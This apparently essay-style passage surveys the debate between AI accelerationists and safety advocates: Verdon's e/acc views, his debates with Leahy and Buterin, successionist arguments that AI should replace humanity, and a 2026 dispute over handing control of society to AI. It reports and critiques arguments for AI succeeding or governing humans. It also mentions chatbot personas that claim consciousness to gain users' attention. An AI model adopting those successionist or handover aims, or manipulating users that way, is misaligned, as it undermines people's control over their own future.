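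Many people want to survive because life contains things worth having. Verdon replies that a society devoted to pleasure would end up with slot machines, drugs and virtual reality. That is a fair objection to hedonism, but few safety advocates want such a society either. Buterin, for example, rejected a comfortable future under the care of benevolent machines because he wanted people to keep control of their own lives.

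Hsu asked Verdon what he would say to someone who accepts that something much better than humans may come along, but for whom nothing could make up for the loss of humanity. Verdon said he understood the feeling, because evolution selects for creatures that want their own genes to continue, but he urged people to look at that contest impartially. He expects some humans to alter their genes, some to merge with machines, and some machines to have no ties to humans at all, and he is "at peace with all these paths".

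Hsu then asked if it was fair to say that e/acc aims to capture more of the energy of the stars, which is "quite a different goal" from human happiness. "Yeah, totally," Verdon answered, but he added that we don't have to leave our brains behind. He called biology "totally underexplored" and noted that a human brain runs on about 20 watts.

Other remarks in the interview are gentler than the *Notes*. Verdon wants humans and AIs to live in symbiosis, and hopes AI will give people longer and healthier lives. He wants to avoid "unnecessary suffering", which is hard to reconcile with his doubt that suffering is objective. He said he used to want no centralisation but now wants a balance, perhaps with a single broad control over AI comparable to the Federal Reserve's influence over the economy. For now he still thinks no regulation is best.

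Liberty may matter to him as much as growth. When asked to describe a future in which safety advocates win, he pictured a world government using a single AI to manufacture public consent. "I would rather die than let that outcome happen," he said. If he cared only about how long civilisation lasts, his answer would depend on whether it would last longer under that government than without it.

His forecasts also differ from those of safety advocates. He thinks the advocates project human greed and fear onto machines that currently have "little to no interest" in their own survival. In his view, dwelling on catastrophe makes it more likely, because people steer towards what they imagine.

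Hsu suggested keeping as much variety as possible while cutting off the small chance of disaster for humanity. Verdon said nobody can do both, since great inventions come from the same unpredictable extremes. The weak point in his use of Fisher's theorem is that when a start-up's gamble fails, other start-ups carry on and people can learn from the failure, but no humans would be left to learn from a gamble that caused human extinction.

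### The debate with Connor Leahy

Some of Verdon's opponents think they disagree with him mainly about forecasts. In *I Debated Beff Jezos and His "e/acc" Army*, Liron Shapira (2025) describes his 2023 debate with Verdon, Bayeslord and other e/acc supporters. Shapira, who thinks doom is extremely likely, says e/acc supporters consider it unlikely that superintelligence will disempower humanity, because that outcome would break their rule that faster technology is always the best bet. Part of the recording covers why Shapira is "e/acc at heart".

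Leahy pressed Verdon harder on his aims in a three-hour debate, ML Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024). They discussed whether society should ban any technology, with leaded petrol as a test case, and whether to publish the designs of F-16 fighter jets. They also discussed whether to optimise for growth or for value, and whether an "ought" can follow from an "is".

Verdon had said that e/acc is about maximising free energy, not entropy. In his oddest test, Leahy asked whether e/acc should then want to trigger false vacuum collapse. Some physicists think empty space might not be in its lowest energy state, in which case a bubble of lower-energy space could form and spread at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything in its path.

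The question is reasonable, though some listeners thought it was asked in bad faith. A man who says he gets his idea of what is good from physics can refuse only by appealing to something else he values, such as the survival of the civilisation that would use the energy.

Verdon conceded at one point that free energy and growth were not his only terminal values. One blogger on the safety side, who took detailed notes throughout, thought his picture of how the world works was remarkably close to both Verdon's and Leahy's, apart from a few differences large enough to change key decisions. Leahy also remarked on the similarity. The blogger complained that Verdon kept moving between modest claims and much stronger ones, so it was hard to tell which he would defend.

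In the modest version, growth usually serves people and central planners usually make things worse. A safety advocate could accept most of that. In the strong version, growth is good whether or not it serves people. Verdon's concession to Leahy rules out growth as his sole aim, but we can't tell from it how much growth he would give up to keep humans alive. His answers to Hsu two years later suggest he may not give up much.

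Leahy also argued that society has to limit competition and that the state ultimately backs those limits with force. Verdon objected during the debate and afterwards accused Leahy online of calling for violence. They disagreed partly about who may restrain whom, a question that no estimate of the risk from AI could settle.

### The debate with Vitalik Buterin

Buterin debated Verdon in March 2026 on a podcast run by a16z, Andreessen's investment firm. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* describes the debate as a contest between e/acc and d/acc. The firm reposted the debate in April, and a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026) presents the issue as whether progress in AI "can or should be steered".

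Coinlive reported that Buterin does not oppose AGI but thinks it would be safer if it arrived in eight years rather than four. He would accept a four-year delay but not a 400-year one.

Someone who reasons this way wants AGI and is weighing what people would lose by waiting for it. At current death rates, people now alive would lose about 3% of what they stand to gain from AGI if it were delayed by four years. Given Buterin's estimate of an 8% or 9% risk of catastrophe, the wait is worthwhile if it removes about a third of that risk. A four-hundred-year delay would deprive everyone now alive of the chance to benefit, whatever it did for later generations.

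Verdon would dispute whether anyone can gain those four years. In the Hsu interview he said that people have no power to stop progress, and that if America and China agreed to pause, both would carry on in secret because the gains are too large. Buterin also questioned whether humanity is able to choose the eight-year path.

Yet Verdon acts as if people can slow progress down. He told the same interviewers that the world is "way more steerable than you think". He founded e/acc to change public opinion and policy, and he credits it with helping to prevent heavy regulation of AI.

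Verdon and Buterin therefore disagree about more than steering. Both want AI in many hands, and both fear a government or company that controls the most powerful system. Buterin would choose slower AI development if it were possible. Verdon expects that keeping that option available would require control over "every ounce of compute", and he considers life under such control worse than death. His expectation is a forecast about governments, but his view that death would be better is a value judgement that Buterin has only partly shared. Buterin also dreads permanent dictatorship, but he has proposed a temporary global cut in computing power as a last resort.

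## Does the wish to see AI succeed humanity separate the camps?

Verdon's willingness to accept AI as humanity's successor would separate the camps if most accelerationists shared it and most safety advocates rejected it. But people mean different things by "successor," and some who would accept one want AI developed slowly.

### Who should inherit the future

People in this debate hold four main views:

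- AI replaces humans, and this is good.
- AI may replace humans if it is worthy of doing so.
- Humans become something else, by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers.
- Humans remain and stay in charge.

The term "successionism" covers both views on which AI takes humanity's place. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel writes that successionists think it is wrong to hold AIs down, or even to align them with human values, because AIs could become morally better than us.

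Elon Musk and the Google co-founder Larry Page had an early clash over the idea at Musk's birthday party in 2015. Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life, and Musk answered that he was "pro-human". Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* that Max Tegmark recalls Page calling digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in "cosmic evolution". These are other people's recollections, and they don't show whether Page wanted digital minds to replace humans or to live beside them.

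Richard Sutton, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, told the Wall Street Journal why he could accept AI succeeding humanity. He compared making AI to having a child, and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn the child off. He sees nothing "sacred" about humankind and points out that most species go extinct. If humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he said, "I think it would be OK." His acceptance depends on a judgement about what makes a universe good. His comparison also leaves out what safety advocates fear most, which is that AI could kill everyone, as no ordinary child could.

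Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, says the purpose of advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor". He describes consciousness as a flame and humanity as the torch carrying it. He asks why we shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and have better experiences than any human can imagine. He thinks it would be silly to tie all moral aspirations to "23 chromosomes" forever. His argument depends on AI being conscious, because otherwise consciousness would end with humanity.

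Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. There Samuel met people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that shape American AI policy. A biologist was excited about merging humans with AI and expected only a select group to make the transition. A researcher at a major AI company said it would be fine if no humans survived, because AIs learn from human text and the human spirit would live on in them. But Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the meeting that he wanted AI to remain a tool.

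Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer and Silicon Valley critic, told the Wall Street Journal that the number of people who would put AI before humans is "small", but that they hold very influential positions. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, likewise found successionism uncommon in San Francisco, though she had overheard people say that humans could disappear if something better took their place. These are impressions from well-placed observers, and nobody quoted here has counted. The list of employers at Faggella's symposium is only weak support for Lanier's remark about influence, because people can attend without agreeing and employees may have no say in company policy. Sutton does not run a large technology company or design its models.

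### What would make a successor worth having

The essayist Scott Alexander at first thought that the values of Page and e/acc were irreconcilable with those of Musk and the effective altruists. But in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), he writes that he can imagine futures that would put him on either side.

In Alexander's optimistic story, AIs resemble humans but are smarter. They live peacefully with humans for a while and then settle the galaxy, where they make art, argue about politics and remember their forebears fondly. Humans stay on Earth or gradually die out. In his pessimistic story, an AI built to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. The AI has no conscious experience and studies science only to make more paperclips. Alexander expects something in between, which he might or might not call a catastrophe, depending on the details.

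He hopes Page and e/acc supporters are considering several of those details. If AIs are not conscious, replacing humans with them might lose everything of value. He would also accept AI successors more readily if they were clearly distinct individuals and not a hive mind. He wants them to have art, philosophy and curiosity. He notes that any AI will study physics if physics helps it reach its goal, but music may be an accident of how human brains developed, and intense training towards a single goal could remove it from an AI.

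Much of this is factual, so evidence about machine consciousness could reduce some people's disagreement about the worth of a world with AIs and no humans (s in the worked example of building now or waiting).

Alexander has an objection that such evidence would not remove. He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill all humans and take Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than us and presumably conscious, yet he thinks even Page would side with humanity. Alexander doesn't consider this prejudice, just as he wouldn't call a Native American racist for opposing being wiped out by English colonists. He appeals to basic rights to life, liberty and property, and would be most willing to accept AI successors that did not take over by force.

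He concludes that AIs worth handing the future to won't appear by default. Making them would take the same work as making AIs that humans could trust to decide humanity's fate. So anyone who wants good successors has a reason to support alignment research, and perhaps to wait for it. Even someone certain that AI will replace humanity should accept a delay that loses 2% of all value if the extra care would make the successors more than about 2% better.

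### Why the idea spreads

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit gave a psychological explanation of successionism. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could end in disaster but keep building it, and they want to see themselves as good. Kulveit argues that this tension makes them receptive to any story that removes it. Other sources of tension are sadness at becoming obsolete, dread of extinction, the wish to be on the winning side and a long experience of technology making life better. A story in which humanity's replacement is noble or inevitable eases all these tensions and presents the builders as heroes.

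In his view, such a story can emerge without anyone designing it. People recombine older ideas, such as contempt for human failings, concern for the welfare of AIs and belief that history has a direction, and the combinations that bring the most relief spread furthest. Chatbots may contribute, because some of their personas gain users' attention by claiming to be conscious and talking about partnership between humans and AI.

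Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but his psychological explanation of why people believe it would work equally well if it were true. A reader made this point in reply, and said people could explain belief in AI risk the same way, by the thrill of knowing a terrible secret. The reader thought most believers had reasoned their way to their position. Kulveit answered that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he had in mind, and that ethics is hard enough for people to find profound-sounding reasons for almost anything. That answer is better evidence against successionism than the psychological explanation is, though it relies on his impression of what philosophers think. Another reader doubted the explanation itself, and suspected that most successionists had never felt the fear or sadness that their belief is supposed to relieve.

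### Humans who become something else

Émile Torres, a philosopher who criticises both camps, argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that the word "successionism" hides how many people want humanity replaced. According to Torres, many technologists who reject a takeover by separate AIs still want post-humans to take over, so long as these are transformed versions of ourselves. Torres gives examples from both sides of the debate over how fast to develop AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that people will have to merge with machines to survive, and signed up to have his brain preserved for uploading. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants a global ban on advanced AI, but Torres says his ideal future is also one of digital minds living in vast computer simulations.

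Torres divides the programme into two steps, creating a post-human species and then replacing humanity with it. People who want the new species but not the replacement hold what Torres calls the "coexistence view". Torres finds this view implausible because ordinary humans would use up resources that post-humans wanted and would have nothing to offer in return.

A supporter of coexistence can reply that Torres's prediction is about what post-humans would do and doesn't show that anyone wants humans to die out. The outcome depends on what post-humans value and what rights ordinary people keep. People already protect many creatures and places that are of no use to them, but they have also destroyed a great many of both, so Torres may be right. Even then, the supporter would be wrong about the future without sharing the successionist's values.

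Samuel points out that "human" has never been a fixed category, which is a different problem for anyone who wants humans to stay as they are. Farming changed the shape of our jaws, for example.

Alexander doubts that merging humans with AI would work. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a human working with a chess program could beat a program alone, but now the human adds nothing. He expects that by the time people can merge with AI, the merged minds will be weaker than AIs on their own. If so, Buterin's hope of keeping humans in charge through merging would fail for technical reasons.

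### The dispute over handing control to AI

In the autumn of 2026 the debate turned to a future in which humans survive but AI governs, a possibility Alexander had defended in an October essay. According to the summary of that essay in *AI: 'Handoverism'* (Parekh, 2026), successionists want AI to rule even at the expense of human interests, and almost everyone in AI safety opposes them. "Handoverists" put human interests first but think aligned AIs in control might serve those interests best, a view Alexander finds plausible. In the version he seems to prefer, people would build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it was fully aligned and ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

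Bentham's Bulldog (2026) had gone a step further in June, arguing in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* for giving AIs most high-stakes decisions once they are aligned and well tested. These would preferably be AIs whose values change as they reflect, so people who handed over decisions on those terms would not know what values the AIs would end up with.

Teslo, a scientist and writer, drew wider attention to the idea on 11 November. She estimated that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community outside the labs held some version of it, and that the share was higher among people in core roles inside them. Her estimate is rough because it comes from conversations during her first weeks in San Francisco. It also combines people who welcome rule by AI with people who are resigned to it. One lab employee told her that he did not prefer this outcome but saw no other option after superintelligence,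 and that he most feared everyone dying. Teslo thinks the promised utopia looks more like a dystopia, and asks what democracy would mean in it.

Two weeks later Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compared this to self-driving cars, saying it makes sense for people to drive much less once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers. Mills also included earlier remarks by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, who had said that people would want to turn "life-critical" cases over to AI, but that in many cases humans should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

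Rival executives supported human control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. He called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He distinguished between letting AI govern, which he opposes, and letting it carry out a task such as designing a cancer drug, which he often favours (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products.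 Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with that criticism (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*).

Observers disagreed about whether to believe Amodei's denial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found it consistent with his other public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought it reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Axios stood by its report, which relied on unnamed people familiar with discussions inside the company and didn't say how many employees held the view. All the executives had commercial reasons to sound reassuring, and Anthropic had sold shares to the public the week before.

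If Amodei means what he says, he would reject government by AI even if it worked better than human government, so forecasts cannot settle his disagreement with an enthusiast for handover. For others, the question of handover depends mostly on forecasts. Not building superintelligence is the only plan Mowshowitz knows of that avoids handover and isn't at least as doomed. Boaz Barak, who also wants humans to keep control, thinks humanity will quickly lose it on its present path, but he hopes people can use trustworthy AIs to monitor and contain the others.

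### Does inheritance predict pace?

The table sets out what seven people have said about speed and about who should inherit or govern the future.

| Person | Pace | Who should inherit or govern |
|---|---|---|
| Verdon | Fast | Any intelligent life, biological or not |
| Andreessen | Fast | Humans, as masters of technology |
| Musk | Has backed calls for caution | Superintelligence, with humanity as its "bootloader" |
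| Alexander | Slow, through a global pause | A godlike AI, if fully aligned |
| Buterin | Slow | Humans merged with AI |
| Amodei | Slow in some areas | Humans, through democracy |
| Altman | Has backed calls for caution | Humans, in control |

Verdon and Andreessen both want AI developed quickly but disagree about whether it should succeed humanity, and the five people who have called for some restraint disagree just as widely. The table covers too few people to show how common each combination of views is, but it does show that a person can accept AI rule and want a pause, or want humans to stay in charge and AI developed as fast as possible.

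Some of these positions are less firm than they look in a table. Musk's comes from a post in October 2026, quoted in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026). He called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Many people read this as consent to replacement, though Musk did not say that humans should disappear. Musk, Altman and Amodei also run companies that compete to build the technology they want handled carefully. Amodei has called for "pacing" the most advanced AI and wants limits on how far AI can develop its own successors without human supervision.

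Alexander's view on pace depends on what other people do. According to Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), Alexander still supports a global pause but rejects a permanent ban, which he says would leave humanity in a "permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". If no pause happens, he wants to keep open a fallback in which careful companies build powerful AI as fast as they can and use their lead to make it safe. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Buterin objects that this fallback is equivalent to an openly domineering plan for American companies to win the race, because both assume that the good side should accelerate.

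Page, Sutton and Faggella are harder to place, because the arguments quoted from them concern who should inherit the future and don't settle how soon. Faggella's ideal of a worthy successor could support going slowly, since people would need time to learn what makes a successor worthy and to test for it. It could also support going quickly, since consciousness may be rare and humanity might destroy itself by other means before it builds a successor.

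Handing control to AI would not necessarily speed up progress either. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, a LessWrong post, suggests that AIs aligned with human values might slow progress soon after taking over, because they too would fear that its pace could cause human extinction.
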